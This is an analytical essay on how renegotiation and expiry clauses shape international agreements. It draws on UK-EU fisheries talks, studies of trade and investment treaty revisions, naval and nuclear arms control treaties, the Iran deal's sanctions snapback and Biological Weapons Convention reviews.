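When Britain left the EU, it wanted control of its fishing waters, which French, Dutch and other European boats depended on. The EU agreed to give up, in stages, a quarter of its catch there, by value, and kept guaranteed full access for five and a half years. After that, unless the two sides agreed otherwise, they would have to negotiate access every year. Britain could then restrict access, but the EU would be entitled to respond, for example by putting tariffs on British fish.

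The other part covered energy, including electricity and gas traded through undersea cables and pipelines between Britain and the EU. Its default was closer to a true expiry, because the terms would stop applying unless both sides agreed to extend them, a year at a time. The matching dates gave both sides leverage, since Britain could threaten to restrict fishing and the EU could threaten to let the energy terms lapse.

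The two sides settled both matters at a summit in London on 19 May 2025, more than a year before the deadline. Britain gave EU boats full access until 30 June 2038, twelve years longer than it had to, after reportedly offering about four. The EU agreed to keep extending the energy terms and to negotiate an agreement that would reduce border checks on food, which Britain wanted badly.

On fish alone, the default favoured Britain, since European boats would have lost their guaranteed access if the talks had failed. Yet Britain conceded more on fish than the EU did. Most British seafood exports go to the EU, so a fishing dispute would have hurt British crews as well. The government also cared more about food exports and energy than about the catch, so it gave ground on fish to get what it wanted on those subjects.

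The approaching deadline may have helped the UK and the EU to agree early, whereas nothing in the USMCA forces a decision on renewal before 2036. But politics also helped, because the Labour government that took office in July 2024 wanted closer ties with the EU. Relations between Canada and the United States, by contrast, were getting worse.

In both cases, the default protected a side that later offered concessions. Continuation of the agreement protected Canada and Mexico, but Trump could still impose tariffs while it was in force. The end of guaranteed access protected Britain's position on fish, but the EU controlled the food and energy terms that Britain wanted. A favourable default lets a government refuse a bad offer on the subject the clause covers, but it helps much less when the other side can bring in a different subject.

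## Do renegotiations usually weaken agreements or extend them?

Researchers who have counted revisions across hundreds of treaties find that governments that revise trade agreements usually extend them. The record for investment treaties is more mixed, because many governments wanted to reduce their obligations and some left. Counting so many treaties is meant to correct for the attention given to famous cases, which are a poor guide to what usually happens. The 2026 review of the USMCA drew attention because it went badly, but most renegotiations attract very little.

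### Trade agreements mostly grow

A 2023 study covers 310 trade agreements signed since 2000. It counts a revision whenever the original parties changed a text they had already signed, and uses newspapers and trade journals to find these changes. The parties had revised 77 of the agreements, some several times, for a total of 147 revisions. The average revision came just under seven years after signature.

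| What the revision did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more market access, for example by cutting tariffs further | 59 | 40% |
| Changed administration only, for example by updating product codes | 46 | 31% |
| Added a new subject, such as services or investment | 23 | 16% |
| Gave more access and added new subjects | 10 | 7% |
| Cut back access | 4 | 3% |
| Increased access in some ways and reduced it in others | 3 | 2% |
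| Created a side agreement, or had an unclear purpose | 2 | 1% |

Of the 147 revisions, 92 opened trade further and only four restricted it. Most changes to market access were small, such as adding a few products to a tariff schedule or recognising more professional qualifications. The restrictions were small too. New chapters on services or investment were more substantial.

The seven-year average covers only agreements that the parties revised. An agreement signed in 2016 and still unchanged may not have had time to be revised. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, accounts for this. It counts the wait for an unrevised agreement as at least the agreement's current age, then estimates what makes the wait shorter or longer.

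In this study, agreements were revised sooner when the partners had similar foreign policies, measured by how they voted in the UN General Assembly. If two partners' votes converged by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the data) after they signed, the expected time to a revision fell by about 24 per cent. A common language shortened that time by about 36 per cent. If governments mainly used revisions to protect struggling industries, recessions should have brought revisions forward, but they did not. The voting result is strong for revisions that added new subjects, but less certain for those that expanded an agreement, where it misses the usual 95 per cent standard of statistical confidence.

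A second negotiation might go further than the first because exporters that gained from the original agreement have more money and more reason to lobby, and because the public pays less attention to a revision than to a new treaty. Australia and New Zealand left services and investment largely out of their trade agreement in the 1980s but provided for a later review of such subjects. In the 1988 review, officials from both countries pushed liberalisation further and overrode businesses that objected.

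The study also finds that trade grew after revisions. It assumes that trade between two countries moves gradually towards a long-run level, closing about 9 per cent of the remaining gap each year. Revisions of all kinds raised that level by about 8 per cent of a standard deviation, and those that widened market access raised it by 22 per cent of a standard deviation. Because the model uses logarithms, the second figure implies that trade more than doubled, which is hard to believe of changes that mostly added a few products to a list. Governments may also revise agreements when they already expect trade to grow. The result is better evidence that revisions do not deter traders than of how much trade they create.

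None of this isolates the effect of a review clause. The main results combine changes that followed a scheduled review, unscheduled changes, and some changes that governments made between signing and ratifying. The results held after controlling for whether an agreement provides for a review of its services chapter, but that control does not measure the outcomes of those reviews.

A renegotiation may also make an agreement more open against the weaker side's wishes. If a large country threatened tariffs to open a smaller one's banking market, the revision would still count as liberalising. The data cannot rule this out because the records often do not show which government asked for the change.

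### Investment treaties and the lessons of arbitration

Bilateral investment treaties protect companies from one country that invest in the other. Most of them let an investor take the host government to international arbitration and claim compensation, for example if the government seizes a mine or passes a regulation that ruins the business. Capital-exporting countries wrote most of the terms, and investors have brought most of their claims against developing countries. Governments have renegotiated or ended about 300 of more than 3,000 investment agreements, according to Thompson, Broude and Haftel (2019), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*

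Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that governments seek new terms once they learn what the old ones mean in practice. Many had signed vaguely worded treaties in a hurry, especially in the 1990s, and discovered the consequences only when an investor sued. To test this, they followed 2,043 treaties and identified 177 renegotiations by 2010. Their model predicts that governments will renegotiate about 15 per cent of treaties within thirty years if the two parties have faced no recent claims, and about 25 per cent if they have faced at least three in the previous three years.

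Governments were more likely to renegotiate after facing claims themselves, but not when claims rose worldwide. South Africa, for example, began to rethink its treaties after European investors challenged its black economic empowerment rules for mining, even though the case ended in a settlement.

This supports Koremenos's idea that states learn how a treaty works by living under it, although here they learned from a lawsuit rather than a scheduled review. Most of these treaties have an initial term of ten years, but about a quarter of the renegotiations took place in the first nine, which suggests that governments with a strong enough reason to renegotiate often did not wait for the initial term to end.

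Learning led some governments to want weaker treaties and others to want stronger ones. Canada sought more freedom to pursue social and economic policies after investors sued it. China, whose companies were investing more abroad, gave investors stronger protection. Haftel and Thompson did not code the direction of each change, so we can't tell from their 177 renegotiations which response was more common. Some of the renegotiations had little to do with learning. Treaties involving a country that had recently joined the European Union were much more likely to be renegotiated, partly because they conflicted with EU law, and Romania alone accounts for almost 40 renegotiations.

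### Who gets the change they want?

A government that dislikes a treaty still needs its partner's consent to rewrite it. Huikuri (2021), in *Withdrawing from International Regimes*, argues that learning about a treaty's drawbacks is therefore not enough, and that a government also needs a good outside option. Argentina had faced 62 investor claims, more than any other country, but had ended none of its investment treaties and renegotiated only one. Ecuador renounced many of its treaties between 2008 and 2010 but at first kept the one with the United States, although investors had used it to bring claims.

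A 2023 analysis tests the argument on 2,623 treaties between 1962 and 2019. It identifies the weaker party at signing mainly by which country invested less abroad, and measures how far the gap between the two economies has narrowed since. Where the gap had narrowed, each further claim against the weaker state raised the chance that the treaty would end or change. The increase was about 0.2 percentage points a year for a pair like South Africa and Germany, and 0.6 points for pairs like China and Norway, where the gap had narrowed much more. Where the gap had widened, as between Bangladesh and South Korea, another claim made no detectable difference.

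These effects are larger than they sound because renegotiation is rare. In Haftel and Thompson's data, states renegotiated only about 0.6 per cent of treaties in a typical year.

The analysis counts terminations and renegotiations together, but when it separates them, weaker states' growing economic power is linked only to unilateral termination. The results therefore don't show that weaker states get better terms as they grow stronger. Renegotiation was more likely when the initially stronger state had faced claims, had a growing economy or had capable officials. Growing economic power seems to have helped weaker states leave, while the stronger states still largely decided when to renegotiate. This fits Haftel and Thompson's finding that catching up with a partner in income per person did not make renegotiation more likely.

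Weaker states that had faced claims and gained bargaining power had more freedom to regulate after their treaties changed. But part of that increase came from ending treaties, which frees a government from its commitments without getting it better terms.

### Leaving in order to renegotiate

A government can also terminate a treaty to start a negotiation. *Strategized Exit* (Wu, 2024) argues that a clause protecting existing investments for years after a treaty ends makes this tactic more attractive. Termination is then only a partial exit, because companies already in the country keep their protection. But companies that have not yet invested lose theirs at once, which gives their home government a reason to renegotiate.

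Indonesia's 2005 treaty with Singapore, for example, was due for renewal in June 2016, but Indonesia announced in 2015 that it would not renew it. Existing Singaporean investments kept their protection for another ten years, but an Indonesian official said that partners who wanted to extend the obligations would have to negotiate a new treaty, as Wu reports. Singapore's prime minister stressed how much investors valued such protection, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018.

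The renewal date gave Indonesia its opportunity, and similar dates are common. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit clauses of more than 2,500 investment treaties. Only 3 per cent let a party leave at any time. Another 49 per cent let a party leave at any time after an initial term, and 35 per cent only during a set window before the treaty renews itself. A government that misses the window has to wait for the next one, which is twenty years later under a treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg economic union.

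The statistical evidence for the tactic is weaker than the Indonesian case. Wu assembled 473 treaties, 160 of which one party had ended unilaterally. In the simplest model, each extra year of protection after exit raises the odds of unilateral termination by about 9 per cent. (The text gives 2.25 per cent, which looks like the average change in the probability rather than the odds.) But the model uses only 212 observations. It also compares unilateral termination with other ways of changing a treaty, so it cannot show whether long protection makes a government more likely to leave than to do nothing. Wu also argues that the effect is strongest when the host economy is slowing, but that estimate is not statistically significant.

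The explanation also changed within weeks. In a draft from the following month, Wu points out that the length of the protection does not determine how soon new investors regain theirs, since that depends on when the two governments sign a new treaty. That draft attributes termination mainly to a country's improved ranking as a place to do business, based on at most 138 observations. Governments clearly do leave treaties in order to renegotiate them, but how often this works, and whether longer protection encourages it, remain open questions.

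### What the samples leave out

All these studies have selection problems, meaning that the cases they include differ systematically from the ones they miss. The most serious is that every trade revision in the 2023 study needed the agreement of both sides, and few governments will agree to lose access to a market. A government that wants to restrict trade is more likely to leave the agreement or impose tariffs in spite of it. The study counts neither as a revision, and it also leaves out reviews that end in refusal. It therefore finds few restrictive revisions partly because of how it defines a revision. The sample also excludes NAFTA, whose renegotiation did the most to damage the reputation of the practice, because the agreement is too old.

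The reliance on press reports may bias the study in the opposite direction. Journalists are more likely to cover a quarrel than a friendly update to a tariff schedule, so the study has probably missed more cooperative revisions than hostile ones.

Researchers can also only study treaties that governments signed. In Huikuri and Shim's data, fewer than one in five pairs of countries signed an investment treaty, and the governments that most feared a later renegotiation may have been the least willing to sign. Huikuri and Shim try to correct for this by first estimating each pair's chance of signing, but the correction is too imprecise to show whether the missing pairs affect their results.

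Finally, a few governments supply much of the evidence on exit. Huikuri and Shim count 176 unilateral terminations between 1995 and 2021, and more than two-thirds came from India (75), Ecuador (25) and Indonesia (21). When one government changes its policy and ends dozens of treaties, a statistical model can count that single decision as dozens of separate ones. Wu reports that the main result holds without India, which is reassuring, but the evidence still comes from a small group of countries.

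### Like-minded partners and unequal ones

The trade and investment findings are consistent if the outcome depends more on the relationship between the parties than on renegotiation itself. Like-minded partners use renegotiation to deepen an agreement because both expect to gain from doing so. Unequal partners are more likely to argue over who bears the burden. An investment treaty between a rich country and a poor one imposes the same duties on both, but investors mostly sue the poorer government, so any change in the rules shifts a burden from one side to the other.

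This reading is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The trade study did not track which partner was gaining power, and the investment studies did not compare partners' UN votes. The difference could also come from the subject matter, since a trade agreement creates exporters on both sides who want it to continue. Unequal partners also did not usually abandon their treaties, at least at first. By 2010, governments had ended only 31 investment treaties, compared with the 177 they had renegotiated. But in 2017, terminations outnumbered new treaties for the first time.

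Arms control is even harder to fit into this pattern, because its most important treaties are between rivals. Rivals seldom vote alike at the UN, and a concession can directly weaken the security of the state that makes it. A sample of trading partners gives little reason to assume that the trade result applies to arms control. If it did, rivals would revise their treaties rarely and slowly. Koremenos's random sample includes security agreements, but it records their clauses, not the results of any renegotiation.

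To test this properly, researchers would need a list of treaties between rivals that included failed reviews and abandoned negotiations as well as successful revisions. For each treaty, they would have to establish the default outcome, which side asked for a change, what each side gave up, and how the military balance had shifted since signing. They would also need to know what each government believed about that balance at the time, which often stays secret for decades. There would still be too few treaties for the methods used to study trade and investment agreements, so researchers would have to rely mostly on close comparison of individual cases.

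## What happens when power shifts before a treaty comes up for renewal?

Four arms agreements between rivals are useful to compare because their clauses on duration differ widely. The naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922 continued until one of them gave notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had no end date, New START had a fixed one, and the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were to lapse at different times over 25 years. While each agreement was in force, the balance of power changed and at least one government came to want different terms.

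### Japan and the naval ratios

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that all three struggled to afford. Their treaty with France and Italy required them to scrap ships, build almost no new battleships for ten years and then keep within fixed totals. Those totals were 525,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

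Japan's admirals had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, saw that limits could work in Japan's favour because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. According to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty*, Isoroku Yamamoto, later Japan's most famous admiral, believed that American factories could outbuild Japan's by far more than the treaty's ratio of five to three.

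The Washington treaty provided for a conference in 1931 to consider technical developments, but the powers met sooner, in London in January 1930. They wanted to limit the numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the treaty had not limited. Japan again asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage. It got about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The United States also agreed to build its last heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would have about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers as well until 1936.

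The London Naval Treaty of 1930 called for another conference in 1935 and stated that none of its terms would prejudice any party's position there. Japan could therefore accept the new limits on its navy without agreeing to them for the future, but everyone knew that the argument over them would reopen in five years.

Many Japanese naval officers thought the government had betrayed them in London, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, in November 1930. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. Japan had also built almost up to its naval limits, while the United States, short of money in the Depression, had stayed well below its own until 1934. The gap between the two fleets was therefore smaller than the treaty ratio implied, although the gap between the two countries' industries had not narrowed.

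In talks in London in late 1934, Japan demanded the right to a fleet as large as the American or British one. Both governments refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice under Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, and this ended the treaty for all five powers. Japan repeated its demand when the full conference opened a year later, and walked out in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France then signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of new warships but not their total tonnage.

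### Would a permanent treaty have held Japan?

The Washington treaty was already nearly permanent, since it would have continued if Japan had done nothing. Japan probably would have left even if the treaty had no exit clause, though leaving would then have meant breaking the law. At the same conference in 1922, Japan had signed the Nine-Power Treaty, promising to respect China's territory. That treaty had neither an end date nor a withdrawal clause, and Japan violated it in Manchuria nine years later.

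The notice period did delay Japan somewhat. The naval limits remained in force until five years after Japan seized Manchuria, and it did not begin building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size, until November 1937.

Leaving the treaty turned out badly for Japan, even judged by its own aims. Once free of the limits, the United States began to use its industrial advantage, and in 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their fleet was about 70 per cent as large as the American one and would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944, compared with the 60 per cent the treaty had guaranteed. That forecast strengthened the case in Tokyo for fighting soon, as the commitment problem would predict.

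Japan's alternative to a treaty was an arms race it would lose, and some of its officers knew this. Domestic politics explains its demand better than any real gain in strength does.

### The permanent treaty that the United States left

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles because both governments feared that if one side could shield itself, the other would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. Its supreme-interests clause let either side withdraw on six months' notice.

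The five-yearly reviews never altered these terms. The only amendment to take effect reduced each side to a single site, and the two governments agreed to it at a summit in 1974, three years before the first review. It also let each side move its site once, provided it gave notice in a review year, but neither did. The 1988 review ended in a quarrel over a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States called a violation. The Soviet Union admitted the violation a year later and agreed to dismantle the radar. In 1997 the United States and Russia signed agreements on which shorter-range defences the treaty allowed, negotiated in the treaty's standing commission rather than at a review. The United States never ratified them.

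By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia was far weaker. American politicians had also begun to worry about missiles from North Korea and Iran. President Clinton's administration asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a missile defense site in Alaska. Russia refused, and the treaty continued unchanged. President George W. Bush proposed that the two countries abandon it together, which Russia also refused. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June.

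The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stayed in force unless a party withdrew, which had protected Russia for about ten years after the Soviet collapse. But the United States could leave quickly and with little immediate harm to itself. President Putin called the U.S. withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he secured a short, binding treaty reducing deployed warheads, although Bush had preferred an informal understanding. The new treaty had no inspections of its own. The greater harm to the United States came in 2018, when Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

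### From START to New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 had a fifteen-year term, and the parties could extend it by five years at a time. They let it expire in December 2009 because both wanted to replace it, although the new treaty was not yet ready. They promised to keep to START's spirit in the meantime, signed New START four months later and brought it into force in February 2011. Neither side had a right to inspect the other's missiles during the fourteen months between the treaties, but this did little harm.

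New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its initial ten-year term was due to end in February 2021. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes President Trump's failed attempt during his first term to bring China into three-way talks. By October 2020, his negotiators had put off China's participation to a later treaty. They instead asked Russia for a freeze on all warheads, including the shorter-range ones that no treaty had limited.

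Russia had wanted to extend New START without conditions. Less than four months before the treaty expired, it offered to freeze all its warheads for a year if the United States asked for nothing more. The Americans also wanted a way to verify the freeze, and the talks stalled. Joe Biden then won the presidential election, and within two weeks of taking office he extended the treaty for the full five years without the freeze.

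Russia's offer suggests that an approaching expiry date can produce concessions, since Russia had long resisted such limits. But the offer led to no agreement, and Russia got the extension it wanted by waiting for a different president.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO governments were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. He promised to keep to the numerical limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty allowed withdrawal but had no clause for suspension. Russia stopped carrying out the part of the bargain it disliked, three years before the treaty was due to end.

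Meanwhile, China, which was not bound by the treaty, was building up its forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. American officials had to plan for two large rivals, only one of which the treaty limited.

In 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after expiry if the United States did the same. Trump never accepted, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. The treaty did not allow a second extension, but Putin's offer did not require one. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, said an extension would not have been beneficial "even if we could have legally extended the treaty". He objected to a treaty with only one nuclear power and to the lack of limits on Russia's shorter-range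 weapons. Russia replied that any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

If New START had been permanent, the United States could still have left on three months' notice. But as with the USMCA, withdrawing openly would have been harder politically than letting the agreement expire, so the limits might have lasted a little longer. Still, the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had no end date, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019, citing Russian violations and China's freedom to build such missiles.

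### What was left in December 2026

By December 2026 no treaty limited the number of American, Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons, and the three governments had scheduled no talks on limiting them. Just after New START expired, the Kremlin said that American and Russian negotiators saw a need to begin talks as soon as possible. Six months later there was still no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

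On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their statement contained no limits and no steps towards any, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries. A Kremlin aide, Yuri Ushakov, later confirmed that the three had not planned any consultations on nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков*. The United States and Russia still carry out some older measures to prevent accidents, including notice of missile launches.

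China has a clear reason to hold back. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis from Portal Obronny, puts the stockpiles at about 600 warheads for China, 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. A freeze would fix China at about a sixth of the American total, a much worse ratio than the one Japan resented. The analysis adds that inspections would hurt China more than its rivals, because a small arsenal survives an attack partly by staying hidden.

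China has asked for better terms before it joins any agreement, as *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* predicts a rising state would. Trump says that when he asks for restraint, Chinese officials ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. China has traditionally held that the two larger powers must make deep cuts first, though Xi did not repeat this in the statement he released before the Shenzhen meeting.

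To get around this problem, the European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China all observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept because it is unlikely to reach that number, but for the same reason the limit would do little to slow its build-up. Without inspections, no country could be sure that the others were keeping to the limit.

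### Iran's expiry dates

The nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's production of enriched uranium and gave the country relief from sanctions. Uranium enriched to a few per cent fuels power stations, while weapons use about 90 per cent. Iran negotiated the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It was a set of political commitments, not a treaty, but the UN Security Council endorsed it. The table shows when some of the restrictions were due to end, using dates from the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* and The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*.

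| Date | Restriction due to end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN embargo on trade in conventional arms |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on ballistic missiles |
| October 2025 | The UN resolution itself, with its power to restore sanctions |
| January 2026 | Limit of 5,060 working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| January 2031 | Limits on enrichment (3.67 per cent) and on the uranium stockpile (300 kilograms) |
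| January 2036 | Monitoring of centrifuge production |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium mines and mills |

(The Iran Primer dates the end of the UN resolution to January 2026. But the resolution counts ten years from the deal's formal adoption on 18 October 2015, so the earlier date is correct.)

Critics argued that these dates allowed Iran to comply, collect the benefits and then expand its nuclear programme once the limits lapsed. AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group, warned in *The Iran Nuclear Deal Expiration Dates and Consequences* (2018) that by 2031 Iran might be able to produce material for a bomb within days. This objection is a version of the argument about rising states, since Iran would be richer and more skilled when its obligations ended.

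The deal's preface, in the annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, gives a different reason for the dates. Iran's programme would go through a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace", and the other governments would gain confidence that it was peaceful. That is close to Koremenos's idea of a trial period. One set of restrictions, due to end in October 2023, could end sooner if inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Such conditions are rare. Finke surveyed START and the Washington and ABM treaties, among others, and found none that specified the conditions under which it would end entirely.

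Supporters also argued that the deal gained time. The US government estimated that it lengthened the period Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Some commitments were permanent, including a ban on certain kinds of weapons work.

Nobody can say whether waiting would have helped, because the deal broke down before the main nuclear limits lapsed. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, partly because of the expiry dates, and demanded that Iran stop enrichment altogether and limit its missiles. Iran refused, and in July 2019 it began to exceed the limits. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, when the deal would still have kept it below 300 kilograms at 3.67 per cent. Critics had compared the deal's expiring limits with permanent ones, but after the American exit no effective limits remained.

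### The sanctions mechanism

In the Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Western governments feared that if they lifted sanctions and Iran then cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back. Resolution 2231 solved this by reversing the default outcome:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
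3. If the Council has not adopted that resolution within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions return.

A Western permanent member of the Security Council could bring back the old sanctions by vetoing a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Russia and China could not prevent this, although they could veto a resolution imposing new sanctions.

Only participants in the Iran nuclear deal could start the process of restoring UN sanctions. When the United States tried to do so in 2020, most Security Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the deal.

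Britain, France and Germany still had the right to restore UN sanctions, but it would expire on 18 October 2025. By that summer Iran was much weaker. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June, and Iran had shut inspectors out of them. The Europeans offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not meet these conditions, and they started the 30-day process on 28 August. In the Security Council on 19 September, Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted to continue sanctions relief, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to Dawn's *Bid to lift UNSC nuclear sanctions on Iran fails to pass* (2025). A week later the Council rejected a resolution to extend the relief, with the same totals, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution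 Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

Nine votes are also enough to pass an ordinary Security Council resolution if no permanent member objects. If the same nine governments had needed to vote for new sanctions, Russia and China could have vetoed them, and the same balance of power and preferences would have led to the opposite legal result.

However, the mechanism could not make anyone enforce the sanctions. Russia and China maintain that the Europeans had no right to use it and that the resolution expired in October 2025. They have also rejected candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In September 2026 the sanctions committee still had neither a chair nor a panel, as The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions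 committee* (2026) reports.

The Europeans could use the threat only once, and they had to do so before it expired. Iran has not readmitted inspectors to the bombed sites. It fought another war with the United States and Israel in 2026, and talks on a new deal had stalled by November. The Americans now want a written promise that Iran will not resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, doubts that any agreement would last. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need an agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports.

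### Was it the clause or the shift in power?

The United States shed limits it no longer wanted when it withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and when New START expired in 2026, even though the first treaty was permanent and the second had an end date. START also expired, but unlike New START it had a successor. What the governments wanted at the time explains these results better than the treaties' duration clauses do.

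The return of UN sanctions on Iran is the clearest case of a clause determining the outcome, because the same vote would have had a different legal result without the clause's rule for breaking a deadlock. The clause worked partly because it required nothing from Iran, Russia or China, whereas a clause meant to keep an unwilling state within a limit needs that state's continuing cooperation.

A state's demands at renewal also depend on who controls its policy, not only on its power. In October 2020, the United States demanded a warhead freeze in return for extending New START. In February 2021, it extended the treaty without one because it had a new president; neither the treaty's terms nor the military balance had changed much. Japan's demand for naval parity likewise followed a change in who controlled its policy, although its industrial position had not improved enough to support the demand.

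These cases also fit poorly with the idea that a stronger party uses renewal to extract concessions. Japan did not get parity in 1934, Russia did not agree to amend the ABM Treaty, and Iran did not give up enrichment in 2018. Each time, the dissatisfied government left the agreement without the terms it had asked for. One likely reason is that a state that gives up ships or warheads at one review will be weaker at the next, as in Fearon's model of concessions, so refusing may be safer even if the agreement ends. The main exception is the London treaty of 1930, which gave Japan modest gains, mostly in smaller ships.

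The clauses did consistently affect how much warning the other side received. Japan's partners had two years' notice and Russia had six months'. The Iran deal had no notice period, and in 2018 the United States stopped taking part on the day Trump announced his decision.

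## Do reviews improve compliance and keep up with technology?

Besides bargaining, governments use reviews to check compliance and to update the rules as technology changes. At the conferences on biological weapons and on certain conventional weapons, one country can block either by objecting, whereas under the Montreal Protocol a large enough majority can tighten the limits for everyone. Comparing these treaties gives some idea of how much the decision rule matters, although they also differ in how easy it is to detect cheating and who pays for compliance.

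### Biological weapons: reports that few governments read

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has 189 parties but no inspectors, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. At their 1986 review conference, the parties tried to partly make up for the lack of inspectors by agreeing to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures. In 1991 they expanded the reports, which now cover high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

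The reporting forms have hardly changed since then, although biology has (scientists developed CRISPR gene editing two decades later). The head of the treaty's small support unit made this point to delegates in August 2025, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). In 2024 a record 113 countries, about 60 per cent of the parties, sent in a report. By August 2025, 35 parties had still never sent one.

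Most countries let only other governments see their reports, and few of those governments read them. The support unit polled about 60 of the officials who handle the reports. Only 7 per cent regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59 per cent hardly ever or never did. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also question whether the reports are complete and accurate.

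The reviews could detect little. In 1986, for example, the Soviet Union helped to create the reporting system while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Defectors revealed the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Participation in reporting has improved recently. The number of parties that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in 2025, and nine countries reported for the first time in 2025. Training probably helped. Since 2022 the support unit has trained almost 1,900 people from 145 member states, and donors paid for a new website that makes reports easier to file. The 2006 review conference deserves some of the credit, since the parties created the unit there. But the reports were never meant to test compliance, as the head of the unit reminded delegates, and a country that files one every year could still be hiding a weapons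 programme.

### The verification protocol

In the 1990s the parties tried to add inspections. A special conference in 1994 set up a group to negotiate a protocol, and by 2001 its chairman had a full text with mandatory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The proposal caused such an uproar that delegates suspended the meeting for a year.

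According to CBW Events, a reporting service run by the analyst Richard Guthrie, several governments wanted to keep negotiating and could have done so if not for the consensus rule. It is less clear what they would have gained. A protocol without the United States would not have opened American laboratories to inspection, and other countries with large biotechnology industries might also have stayed out.

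The parties did not return to verification until 2022, when their ninth review conference created a working group. The group's mandate was to develop measures "including possible legally binding measures" (Littlewood and Lentzos 2024, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock".

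The working group has spent 55 working days on substance since then. Its draft would set up a mechanism to advise the parties on new science, another to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes, and further talks on what verification might cover. By the end of August 2026, delegates had marked 93.5 per cent of the text in green, meaning agreed, or in yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a paragraph on annual reports, and everyone accepted a revised version that afternoon.

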